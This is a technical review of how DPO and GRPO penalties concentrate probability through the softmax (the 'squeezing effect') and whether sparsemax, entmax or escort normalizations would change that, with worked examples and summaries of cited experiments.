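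Ren and Sutherland also simulated a single step with 50 classes. The model initially gave fairly high probabilities to classes 5 to 11, with class 11 the highest. Penalizing class 11 moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered all the others, including those of classes 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reproduces the effect in a similar classifier, without a language model.

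*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains the same behaviour through the curvature of the loss. With respect to the logits, that curvature is the softmax Jacobian. Ordinary training shrinks the gap between prediction and target fastest along the directions of highest curvature, and a negative step widens it fastest there too. In the four-token example, moving along the direction of highest curvature mainly shifts probability between tokens 1 and 2. Penalizing token 4 therefore widens the gap between tokens 1 and 2 from 0.209 to 0.308, although the step targets neither.

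### Why the push does not fade

The most likely token still gains when the rejected token has almost no probability left to lose, because the loss contains the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of *p_y* is *p_y* times the gradient of log *p_y*, so it shrinks to zero as *p_y* does, while the gradient of log *p_y* keeps its size. If the step above had lowered the probability of token 4 instead of its logarithm, token 1 would have moved only from 0.532 to 0.534. With the logarithm, even a token with a probability of one in a million has its logit lowered by almost the full step.

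DPO's updates weaken as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, not simply as the rejected response becomes less likely. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for each logit, which is scaled at every token by βσ(−*m*), where *m* is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. At the start of training, *m* is zero and this weight is β/2. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to a fifth of its starting value only when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 3.5 billion times what it was under the reference model. Spread over 100 tokens, that is an increase of about 25% per token, so the updates do eventually weaken on long responses.

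Fixed preference datasets make the problem worse. If people or other models wrote the rejected responses (off-policy training), many of the tokens in them are unlikely under the model being trained, but DPO still penalizes them. On-policy training samples responses from the current model, so most of their tokens are likely under that model, and the penalties are closer to the case in the last row of the table.

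### The experiments with language models

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of responses the model never trained on, such as rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, unrelated answers and random strings of words.

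Under DPO, the margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing, as intended. But after an initial rise, the preferred response also lost probability, as did the rephrasings. To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90.

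Longer SFT before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster. This agrees with two of the predicted trends, since longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

These measurements show that probability moved to the top tokens, but they don't show that the softmax caused the shift. The total probability of the most likely tokens would rise with almost any kind of concentration, and every model in the study had a softmax output.

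Ren and Sutherland's remedy comes closer to testing the mechanism. They ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then DPO as usual. If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected responses, making them more likely beforehand should weaken it. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, the log-probability of the top tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than with the standard procedure, and the other responses lost probability more slowly. Two language models then compared the two procedures' answers to 1,000 test questions. The table gives the share of comparisons that the modified procedure won after the same number of DPO epochs.

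| DPO epochs | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model is slightly worse before DPO, which makes sense because it was trained on bad answers, and better afterward. The two judges' scores differ on how much better, and the comparison excluded degenerate responses such as endless repetition. The modified model also saw twice as many responses during SFT, and its DPO run used a different reference model. The result fits the squeezing account well, but these two training differences may explain some of the gain.

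### Where the softmax cancels out

The derivation so far covers only the penalty on the rejected response, whereas DPO raises the preferred response at the same time. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same set of logits, because the prompt and all earlier tokens are identical. If *w* is the preferred token and *l* the rejected one, the difference of their log-probabilities is

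$$\log p_w - \log p_l = \Big(z_w - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_l - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_w - z_l$$

The softmax denominators cancel. A training step raises *z_w*, lowers *z_l* by the same amount and leaves every other logit alone.

If the logits can move freely, the preferred token must then gain probability. No other token's exponential increases, so the sum of the exponentials grows by a smaller factor than the preferred token's exponential. Suppose DPO prefers token 3 to token 4 in the example, and a step raises token 3's logit by 1 and lowers token 4's by 1. The probabilities become 0.448, 0.272, 0.272 and 0.008. Token 3's probability more than doubles, and the probability of token 1, which squeezing would have favoured, falls from 0.532 to 0.448.

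Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and credit it to Razin and colleagues. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, as they are after the first token where the two responses differ, because the model then predicts the rest of each response from a different context. In the rejected context there is only a downward push, so squeezing can take full effect.

Squeezing can also occur at the first differing token if the loss gives the two responses unequal weights. Some preference losses divide each response's log-probability by its length, so the tokens of a shorter response count for more. If the rejected response is shorter, the chosen response's softmax term cancels only part of the rejected response's term, and the remainder raises the logits of the likely tokens.

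With equal weights and free logits, though, the preferred response should never become less likely. Its probability rises at the first token where the two responses differ, as shown above, and training only pushes it up at every later token. The fall that Ren and Sutherland measured must therefore involve the network parameters that different contexts share. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), separates the influence of one training example on another into three factors: the gap between prediction and target, the similarity of the two examples as the network represents them, and the normalization. Squeezing in a rejected context can affect a preferred one only if the similarity is high enough.

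Hidden states from different samples often point in similar directions. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, although some pairs in the Qwen model were close to 0. But training also pushes up the probability of preferred responses through the same shared weights, which counteracts the squeezing. Which effect is stronger depends on the lengths of the responses, the distributions in each context and the similarities between them. Ren and Sutherland leave this interaction to future work, so their proof establishes squeezing for a penalty on its own and not for DPO as a whole.

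Razin and colleagues provide a case that squeezing can't explain. They trained models on a single prompt whose preferred and rejected responses were one token each. The preferred token's probability still fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", for instance, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. The same happened in models that had skipped SFT. Since the denominators cancel here, the cause must lie in how the network produces its logits. They trace it to similarities between the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix.

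### Does the same thing happen in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning also penalizes some responses, but it samples them from the current model. Most recent studies look at training for mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the answer, rather than training on human preferences. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then raises the probability of every token in the above-average responses and lowers it for every token in the rest. Entropy often falls close to zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

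*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, explains the collapse without any reference to penalties. Training reinforces whatever succeeded, so the model explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. It adds that raising the winners lowers entropy by definition, which isn't quite right, because it depends on how likely the winner was. For the four tokens, which start with an entropy of 1.050, one step of size 1 leads to these entropies:

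| Step | On token 1 (most likely) | On token 4 (least likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.861 | 1.235 |
| Penalty | 1.101 | 0.914 |

Preference optimization concentrates probability both by rewarding likely tokens and by penalizing unlikely ones. The second effect is called the squeezing effect, and papers disagree about which matters more.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) point to the rewards as the cause of this concentration. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and then repeated the training with only some of the tokens. They also varied the clipping, a rule that stops rewarding or penalizing a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled. By default, penalties stop once the probability has fallen by 20%.

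| Training run | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 |
| Penalties stop after a 28% fall | 0.016 |
| Penalties stop after a 12% fall | 0.047 |

Training with rewards alone reproduced the collapse, while training with penalties alone more than doubled the entropy. This is strong evidence that squeezing isn't the main cause of collapse in this kind of training. It may still play a smaller part, because more entropy remained in the clipping runs when the penalties stopped earlier. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that the tighter limit keeps unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely.

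Two papers from 2026 give squeezing a larger role. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that it occurs in GRPO and can trigger entropy collapse. They derive the effect from the softmax but don't measure it directly. Their experiments measure the share of competition problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. After GRPO on 3,000 questions, this share fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on four of five test sets, including a drop from 40% to 23% on one. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five. They suspect that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution, which would make squeezing stronger, but a loss of variety caused by rewards would look the same.

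Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, combine the two routes. In their account, rewards first concentrate the distribution and suppress valid alternatives. Later penalties fail to restore those alternatives because the probability they free goes mostly to tokens that are already likely. Squeezing is then less a cause of the collapse than a reason it doesn't reverse. Wang and colleagues write the penalty with the gradient of *p*, which shrinks for unlikely tokens, whereas Ren and Sutherland use the gradient of log *p*, and each is right for its setting. In on-policy training, a token with probability *p* appears in a fraction *p* of the samples and contributes the full gradient of log *p* each time, so its average contribution is *p* times the gradient of log *p*, which equals the gradient of *p*. In a fixed dataset, how often a token appears doesn't depend on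 its probability under the model, so the gradient of log *p* isn't scaled down for unlikely tokens.

That difference largely reconciles the findings, but rarity alone doesn't fully explain them. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate the change in entropy for a softmax model with freely adjustable logits. If the advantages are unrelated to which token the model drew, the contributions of likely and unlikely tokens cancel for small steps, so entropy changes only through clipping. Without clipping, entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, as one would expect in a model that is usually right. In that case, penalties on unlikely tokens should also lower entropy, so the rise to 0.884 in the penalty-only run looks puzzling.

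Clipping probably explains much of it. In the four-token example, one step cuts token 4 to a quarter of its starting probability but leaves token 1 with two thirds, so an unlikely token reaches the clipping limit much sooner. Park and colleagues find that clipping penalties raises entropy for the top-heavy distributions typical of pretrained models. GRPO also penalizes every token of a wrong answer, and most of those tokens were likely when the model sampled them. The penalties that remain after clipping therefore fall mostly on likely tokens, which spreads probability out. DPO doesn't clip individual tokens, so squeezing should matter more there, especially with a fixed dataset. No study has yet measured both squeezing and spreading in the same model under both GRPO and DPO.

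*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that the longer a Qwen model had gone through SFT, the more severely its entropy collapsed under GRPO. This looks similar to DPO, where longer SFT sped up the decline of other responses. The paper's explanation, which doesn't rely on squeezing, is that once a model gives nearly the same answers every time, all the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and learning stops. A DeepSeek model given identical GRPO training kept enough variation in its rewards to avoid this.

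## Would the concentration disappear under another normalization?

Another normalization would weaken the squeezing effect in some cases and strengthen it in others. The result depends on the loss as much as on the normalization, because together they determine how far each logit moves. The derivations below repeat the single-step softmax analysis for other normalization functions. They assume that logits can move freely, whereas in a language model, shared weights would add other effects.

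### Sparsemax with a log-probability loss

Suppose training still pushes down log *p_y* for a rejected token *y*, but the probabilities come from sparsemax. If *y* is one of *m* tokens in the support, a step of size η changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\frac{\eta}{p_y}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big), \qquad \Delta z_i = \frac{\eta}{m\,p_y} \quad (i \neq y,\ i \text{ in the support})$$

These changes add up to zero, so the threshold τ doesn't change and each probability changes by the same amount as its logit. Every other token in the support gains equally. For example, the logits 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. Penalizing the third token with a step size of 0.02 lowers its logit by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.05, which gives 0.583, 0.383 and 0.033. The top token gets half of the lost probability. With a small softmax step from the same starting probabilities,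 it would get 88%.

The drawback is the division by *p_y*. With the same step size, a second step would lower the third logit by 0.4, four times as much as the first, and remove the token from the support. The probabilities would then be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the loss would have no usable gradient.

The steps become very large when the rejected token has a low probability. With four tokens in the support and a rejected token at probability 0.0001, a step size of 0.01 lowers that token's logit by 75 and raises the other three by 25 each. The output hardly changes, because the differences between those three logits stay the same. But the logits of tokens outside the support don't change, so they end up 25 further below the threshold. In a real network, a change that large would probably damage predictions in other contexts too.

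### Sparsemax with its own loss

The Fenchel-Young loss for sparsemax avoids the division. Reversing this loss lowers the rejected logit by η(1 − *p_y*) and raises every other logit by η*p_i*. The rule is the same for softmax, but sparsemax probabilities respond differently, and their response depends on whether the rejected token is in the support.

If it is, the logit changes again add up to zero and τ does not change. As long as the step doesn't push the rejected token out of the support, every other token's probability grows by the same fraction, η. With a step size of 0.1, probabilities of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133 become 0.587, 0.367 and 0.047. The first token remains 1.6 times as likely as the second, so there is no squeezing among the tokens that gain.

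If the rejected token is already outside the support, the logits inside it rise by η in total and τ rises by η/*m*. A token then gains probability only if its probability is above the average, 1/*m*. In the earlier four-token example, the logits 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 give sparsemax probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Penalizing token 4 with a step size of 1 changes the logits to 2.75, 1.75, 0.5 and −2. Token 1 now leads by exactly 1 and takes all the probability. Under the softmax, the same penalty raised token 1 only from 0.532 to 0.606. Sparsemax concentrates the probability more here, even though the rejected token already had zero probability. Further penalties don't change the output, but they keep widening token 1's lead, which makes the collapse harder to reverse.

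A training rule could avoid this case by skipping the penalty when the rejected token has probability zero. Under softmax, this rule would never apply, because every token's probability stays above zero.

Skipping penalties would not reduce the concentration that comes from rewarding likely tokens. In the same example, one SFT step of size 1 on token 1 raises its probability to 1 under sparsemax, compared with 0.700 under softmax. Sparse outputs would therefore not remove the main cause of entropy collapse that Jin and colleagues identified in GRPO.

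### The rest of the entmax family

The Jacobian that Peters and colleagues derived for entmax, with its weights *s_i* = *p_i* to the power 2 − α, gives the result for any α. Let *S* be the sum of the weights. For a small step against log *p_y*, every other token changes by

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_y^{1-\alpha}\,\frac{s_i}{S}\Big(s_i + s_y - \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{S}\Big)$$

For a small step against the matching Fenchel-Young loss, the change is

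$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, s_i\Big(p_i - \frac{\sum_j s_j p_j - s_y}{S}\Big)$$

Both formulas reduce to the softmax result at α = 1. They also cover α below 1, where every token still has a positive probability but the distribution has heavier tails than the softmax. As a token's logit falls, its probability shrinks as a power of the gap instead of exponentially.

The factor *p_y* to the power 1 − α in the first formula determines how strongly a step penalizes rare tokens. For a rejected token with a probability of 0.0001, the factor is 0.01 at α = 0.5, 1 under the softmax (α = 1), 100 at α = 1.5 and 10,000 at α = 2. The table shows what happens to the top token when a step of size 0.01 penalizes the least likely of four tokens with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001.

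| Normalization | Change in top token, log-probability loss | Change in top token, matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | +0.000007 | +0.0005 |
| Softmax (α = 1) | +0.0008 | +0.0008 |
| 1.5-entmax | +0.0741 | +0.0016 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | +0.00003 | +0.0027 |

With the matching losses, concentration grows steadily with α, and 1.5-entmax falls between softmax and sparsemax. With the logarithm, 1.5-entmax is by far the worst of the four. It multiplies the step by 100 and still favours likely tokens, so the second and third tokens drop to 0.276 and 0.050. Sparsemax multiplies the step by even more but shares the gain equally, so the surviving tokens stay almost where they were.

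The comparison holds the step size fixed, but networks trained with different normalizations would learn logits on different scales, so the sizes are only a rough guide. Heavier tails also have a drawback when the rejected token is fairly likely. For the probabilities 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, a penalty on the third token also lowers the second at α = 0.5, while 1.5-entmax with the logarithm gives the top token 65% of the probability the third loses. The advantage of α = 0.5 comes from penalties on rare tokens fading out, not from sharing probability more evenly.

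### The escort transform

For the escort transform with power *k* and positive scores, let *Z* be the sum of the scores' *k*-th powers. A step against log *p_y* then raises every other score by

$$\Delta z_i = \frac{\eta k\, z_i^{k-1}}{Z}$$

Each score's proportional increase is η*k* times *z_i* to the power *k* − 2, divided by *Z*. At *k* = 2 this is the same for all the other tokens, so the ratios between their scores don't change. Smaller scores grow proportionally faster when *k* is below 2, which spreads the probability, and larger scores do when *k* is above 2, which concentrates it. If one score is twice another, its proportional increase is half as large at *k* = 1 and four times as large at *k* = 4.

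With *k* = 2, we can start from the softmax probabilities in the four-token example, 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026, and scale the scores so that their squares add up to one. Penalizing token 4 with a step size of 0.01 changes the probabilities to 0.546, 0.331, 0.122 and 0.002, so all three other tokens gain. But token 4's score falls by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the score, so small scores overshoot easily. A step size of 0.05 takes it from 0.163 to −0.435. Because the transform depends only on the score's size and not its sign, token 4's probability rises to 0.139, more than five times its original value.

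The escort transform also has no matching Fenchel-Young loss. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove that no regularizer can produce the transform, because its Jacobian isn't symmetric. Training with it therefore has to use log loss or expected reward as the objective.

### What reinforcement learning theory adds

Mei and colleagues proposed the escort transform for a different problem, in which reinforcement learning gets stuck on a mediocre action. The softmax scales each action's gradient by its probability, so a good action that the model rarely chooses gets only a small update.

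Suppose three actions have rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 and softmax probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.695, so the advantages are −0.495, 0.205 and 0.305. Multiplying by the probabilities gives logit gradients of −0.149, 0.133 and 0.015. The second-best action's logit rises so much faster than the best action's that the best action loses probability, even though its own logit rises. Mei and colleagues call this attraction toward poor choices the softmax gravity well.

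In their experiments, the time to escape was inversely proportional to the starting probability of the best action, and they prove a lower bound of the same form. The bound holds even with exact gradients, so better sampling alone wouldn't remove the delay. The escort transform weakens the signal for unlikely actions less than softmax does, so the starting point matters less. At *k* = 2, a small step changes each action's probability by a fraction proportional to that action's advantage, so the best action grows fastest in the example above.

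With *k* = 2, escort policies reached the best action quickly in random problems with 10, 50 and 100 actions. They also reached the main goal in a small maze with four lesser goals, where softmax training often stalled. When Mei and colleagues trained a neural network on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using gradients from small batches, an escort policy with *k* = 4 avoided the plateaus that slowed the softmax. These tests support the claim that the normalization can hold back learning from rewards. But they involve at most 100 actions and measure reward, speed or classification error rather than variety or calibration.

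Mei and colleagues show that in ordinary classification, cross-entropy falls exponentially under the escort transform with *k* = 2, but eventually only in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps under the softmax. Faster convergence may not be good for calibration, because the model also approaches certainty sooner on examples with wrong or debatable labels.

Later tests were less favourable. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* confirms that the gravity well is weaker with the escort transform but finds three drawbacks:

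- It unlearns as slowly as the softmax. After *n* updates toward one of two actions, both need at least *n* opposite updates to return to the starting point.
- In random environments with 100 states, it worked over the narrowest range of learning rates of the five methods compared.
- At high learning rates, it sometimes diverged as scores bounced across zero, the same overshoot as in the calculation above.

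Garg and colleagues tested the escort transform on two control tasks, MountainCar and Acrobot, and swapped the left and right actions halfway through training. On MountainCar, the escort transform slightly outperformed their own method, which keeps the softmax but uses a different gradient estimator. On Acrobot, their method did better, and the escort results depended somewhat on *k*. Part of the benefit is therefore available without replacing the softmax.

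The newest theory favours heavier tails over sparsity. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of normalizations that includes the entmax formula with α between 0 and 1. It pairs each normalization with a penalty built from the same function, as softmax pairs with Shannon entropy. When each state has its own freely adjustable logits, the number of samples the analysis requires grows exponentially with the difficulty of the problem under softmax, but only polynomially when α is below 1. The paper excludes α above 1 because sparse outputs make the objective non-smooth. It also notes that the escort guarantees rely on increasing step sizes and don't extend to gradients estimated from samples, which are the kind used to train language models.

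Labbi and colleagues then changed both the output function and the entropy bonus in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, values of α below 1 beat ordinary PPO slightly, and the gap widened as they added noise to the rewards. On DeepSea, where only one long sequence of moves earns the reward, α = 0.7 did best on the largest grids. No single α was best everywhere. Because they made both changes together, the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

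*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem* contrasts sparsemax with a method that adjusts the probabilities directly and then projects them back onto valid values. Under that method, an excluded action can return if its estimated value rises. Sparsemax also uses a projection, but training differentiates through it, so excluded actions get no gradient and can't return this way. Sparse policies over tokens are still possible. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) trains one to choose the words of a prompt, using an entropy term that contains ½(1 − *p*) instead of −log *p* and so stays finite when *p* is zero. The method estimates a value for each token and computes the sparse probabilities from those values, so an excluded token can return when its estimate improves.

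### What DPO would need with sparse outputs

DPO assumes that probabilities can stand in for rewards. In their proof, Rafailov and colleagues require the reference model to give every response a positive probability. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the same condition for each next token. With sparse outputs, the loss breaks if either the current or the reference model gives zero probability to even one token in either response.

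The trained model and the reference model must also have the same support. The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so it has the same support as the reference. A sparse model can't represent that optimum if the reference is an ordinary softmax model. A sparse reference makes the KL penalty infinite outside its support, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a wider family of penalties the same way. The most consistent setup would run SFT with the sparse normalization first and use a frozen copy of the result as the reference. Even then, the supports could diverge during training.

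DPO would also need a substitute for the log-ratio. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) generalizes DPO by replacing the KL penalty with other divergences, each built from a function *f* of the ratio between the current and reference probabilities. In the loss, the derivative *f*′ replaces the logarithm. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) lists several divergences that qualify, including KL in both directions and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. All of these experiments and formulas change the penalty, not how the model turns logits into probabilities.

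None of the permitted choices solves the problem of zeros. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a loss of this kind follows from the RLHF objective only if *f*′ goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, which is equivalent to requiring the best policy to give every response a positive probability.

For example, with *f*(*t*) = (*t*² − 1)/2, the derivative is *t*, which is finite at zero, and the best policy is sparse. Two bad responses can then both have probability zero even though their rewards differ, so DPO can't recover the rewards from the probabilities. Training could still use the difference of the two ratios as a loss, but the derivation from the RLHF objective would no longer justify it.

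The requirement on *f*′ that makes the DPO derivation work also rewards pushing the probability of a rejected response down without limit. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that the loss can reach its minimum by driving that probability to zero. This holds for any reference model and any positive probability of the preferred response, however low.

Fenchel-Young losses offer another substitute. Under the softmax, a response's log-probability is minus the sum of its token losses, so one could replace each log-probability with minus the sum of the matching sparse losses. This sum stays finite even when a token has zero probability. At the first token where the two responses differ, the part of the loss that depends on the normalization is the same for both tokens, so it still cancels and leaves *z_w* − *z_l* under any of these normalizations. Changing the normalization would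 therefore directly affect the gradient at that token only through the overall weight of the update. But at later positions in the rejected response, the loss would again penalize tokens outside the support, which is the case where sparsemax concentrates probability most.

Training on a fixed dataset raises the same difficulty outside language modelling. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025) studies sparse policies that learn from logged actions, some of which have zero probability under the policy. One earlier workaround replaces such an action with the nearest one the policy can produce. Another samples only from the policy itself. Policies trained with either workaround learned slowly on a simulated running robot.

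Their solution trains two policies. The "fat" policy has heavy tails and learns from the dataset, where it gives every action a positive probability. The "thin" policy is sparse and learns to match the fat one using its own samples. In a simulated medical treatment task, where unsafe doses lower the reward, this method scored highest, and it was the only one that settled on a narrow band of doses while still choosing among them at random. It also performed well against standard methods on simulated robots.

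These tasks have continuous actions, such as doses and forces, and Zhu and colleagues did not test language models. The equivalent for DPO would be to train a softmax model on preferences and then train a sparse model to imitate it. That would avoid infinite losses, but the softmax would still shape the preference training, so any squeezing could happen before the sparse model started training.

Heavier-tailed outputs, with α below 1, keep every response's probability positive, so the standard DPO loss works unchanged. This makes them easier to test with DPO than sparsemax. By the calculation above, the loss's penalties on rare tokens would fade, although the evidence for these outputs so far comes from small control tasks.

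## What happened when language models were trained with another normalization?

Researchers have trained language models with sparse outputs since at least 2019. All the known experiments use supervised training, which raises the probability of example texts and never penalizes a rejected response, so they can't test the squeezing effect directly. But they show whether a language model can learn with a sparse output, and whether fine-tuning then concentrates probability less.

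### From translation to open-ended text

The first tests were in translation and in morphological inflection, where a model produces a word form such as "walked" from "walk" and a grammatical label. Peters and colleagues found that entmax models consistently beat softmax models on both tasks. The entmax models sometimes gave positive probability to so few outputs that the search could check them all and identify the most likely one. Some of the models also used entmax in their attention layers, so the output function may not account for the whole gain. Both tasks have few correct answers, which suits an output function that gives most tokens zero probability.

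*Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) applied entmax to open-ended text. Sampling directly from a softmax model often produced incoherent text, because the many unlikely tokens together held a lot of probability. Developers therefore cut off this tail with top-k or top-p sampling, although training had used the full distribution. The paper removed this mismatch by training with the entmax loss and sampling from the entmax probabilities. The resulting text was more diverse and less repetitive than text from top-k or top-p sampling, and human judges found the stories and conversations more engaging and coherent.

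Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, was no longer usable because the new normalization could give a correct token zero probability. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so a single zero makes it infinite. One proposed replacement, the sparsemax score, adds the correct token's probability to the entropy ½Σ*p*(1 − *p*). For sparsemax probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, the score is 0.94 if the first token is correct and 0.19 if the third is. A model that puts all its probability on a wrong token scores 0.

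### Fine-tuning a softmax model with a sparse loss

Aligning a current model using a sparse output normalization would require starting from weights pretrained with the softmax. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* that this can work. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model, to summarize texts. The sparsemax and 1.5-entmax losses both gave higher scores than cross-entropy on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary.

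They also pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of web text. The softmax model predicted 48.66% of next tokens correctly, the 1.5-entmax model 48.70% and the sparsemax model 46.75%. The moderate sparsity of 1.5-entmax therefore did not reduce accuracy, while sparsemax reduced it by about two percentage points.

Roulet and colleagues then generated summaries from the fine-tuned models, once with the function that matched the training loss and once with the softmax. The scores were nearly identical, so they attribute the differences between models to training rather than generation. That fits the idea that the normalization acts mainly through the gradients. But their language-model tests used only accuracy and ROUGE-2, neither of which measures whether a model still gives varied answers.

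### Changing only the generation step

The reverse swap keeps softmax training and uses sparsemax only to generate text. Ji and colleagues derive this decoding rule to avoid sampling nonsensical tokens without choosing a cutoff by hand. The experiments they summarize compare a different decoder, Best-of-K, with ordinary and top-k sampling, so they don't measure how well sparsemax generation works.

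Applying sparsemax to a model trained with softmax would probably make its output less varied. Suppose the model has learned that one token follows in 90% of cases and another in 10%. Under softmax, their logits differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Sparsemax gives the likelier token all the probability once the gap reaches 1, so the second token would never appear. Ji and colleagues derive a version with an adjustable strength λ, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by λ first, as a temperature does. With λ = 3, the split would be 87% to 13%, but λ would have to be tuned.

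### Training with sparsemax, generating with the softmax

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (*TS2*, 2026) trained with a modified sparsemax loss and generated with the softmax. They wanted to keep a few plausible next tokens at meaningful probabilities while pushing all the others close to zero. Cross-entropy works against keeping several plausible tokens because it lowers the probability of every token except the one in the training example, including good alternatives.

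Their loss, sparsemax+, has two parts:

$$L = \Big[-z_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in S}(z_j^2 - \tau^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big] - w\,\log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \notin S,\, i \neq y} p_i\Big)$$

Here *y* is the correct token, *S* is the sparsemax support, τ is the sparsemax threshold and *p_i* is a softmax probability. The weight *w* sets the strength of the second part. The paper calls this weight α, but it is unrelated to the α of entmax.

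The first bracket is the ordinary sparsemax loss. The term −*z_y* lowers the loss as the correct token's logit rises, the sum penalizes the logits of all tokens in the support, and the constant ½ makes the loss zero once the correct token's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1. The gradient with respect to the logits is the sparsemax probability minus the target, so it is zero for wrong tokens outside the support.

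This causes trouble when the model generates with the softmax. A token whose score is just over 1 below the leader's has a sparsemax probability of zero, but its softmax probability is still more than a third of the leader's. In the worst case, the correct token leads 127,999 others by exactly 1, so the sparsemax loss is zero, but the softmax gives the correct token a probability of only about 0.002%. The correct token would need a lead of nearly 12 to reach 50%. Xu and colleagues prove that the largest share of softmax probability the tail can hold approaches 100% as the vocabulary grows.

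The second part of the loss penalizes this tail. It adds up the softmax probabilities of all wrong tokens outside the support and grows with their total. The table shows the gradients for the running four-token example when token 1 is correct and *w* is 0.25. It also includes GEM, the main rival method.

| Loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.468 | 0.323 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
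| GEM | −0.383 | 0.302 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Sparsemax | −0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax+ | −0.273 | 0.236 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

The penalty brings the softmax back into training. As Xu and colleagues note, it is the cross-entropy of a softmax model whose target is the whole set of plausible tokens. Once the correct token leads by 1, that set contains only the correct token. The sparsemax part is then zero, leaving ordinary cross-entropy at a quarter of its usual strength. TS2 therefore keeps sharpening the distribution past the sparsemax margin, but more slowly.

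### GEM, a rival that keeps the softmax

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a new loss called GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization. Cross-entropy lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability. GEM takes these proportions from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, obtained by dividing the logits by a number β below 1. Most of the downward push then falls on the likely wrong tokens, so the unlikely ones largely keep their logits without a new normalization. In the extreme case of β = 0, only the top token's logit is lowered, and training stops as soon as the correct token ranks first.

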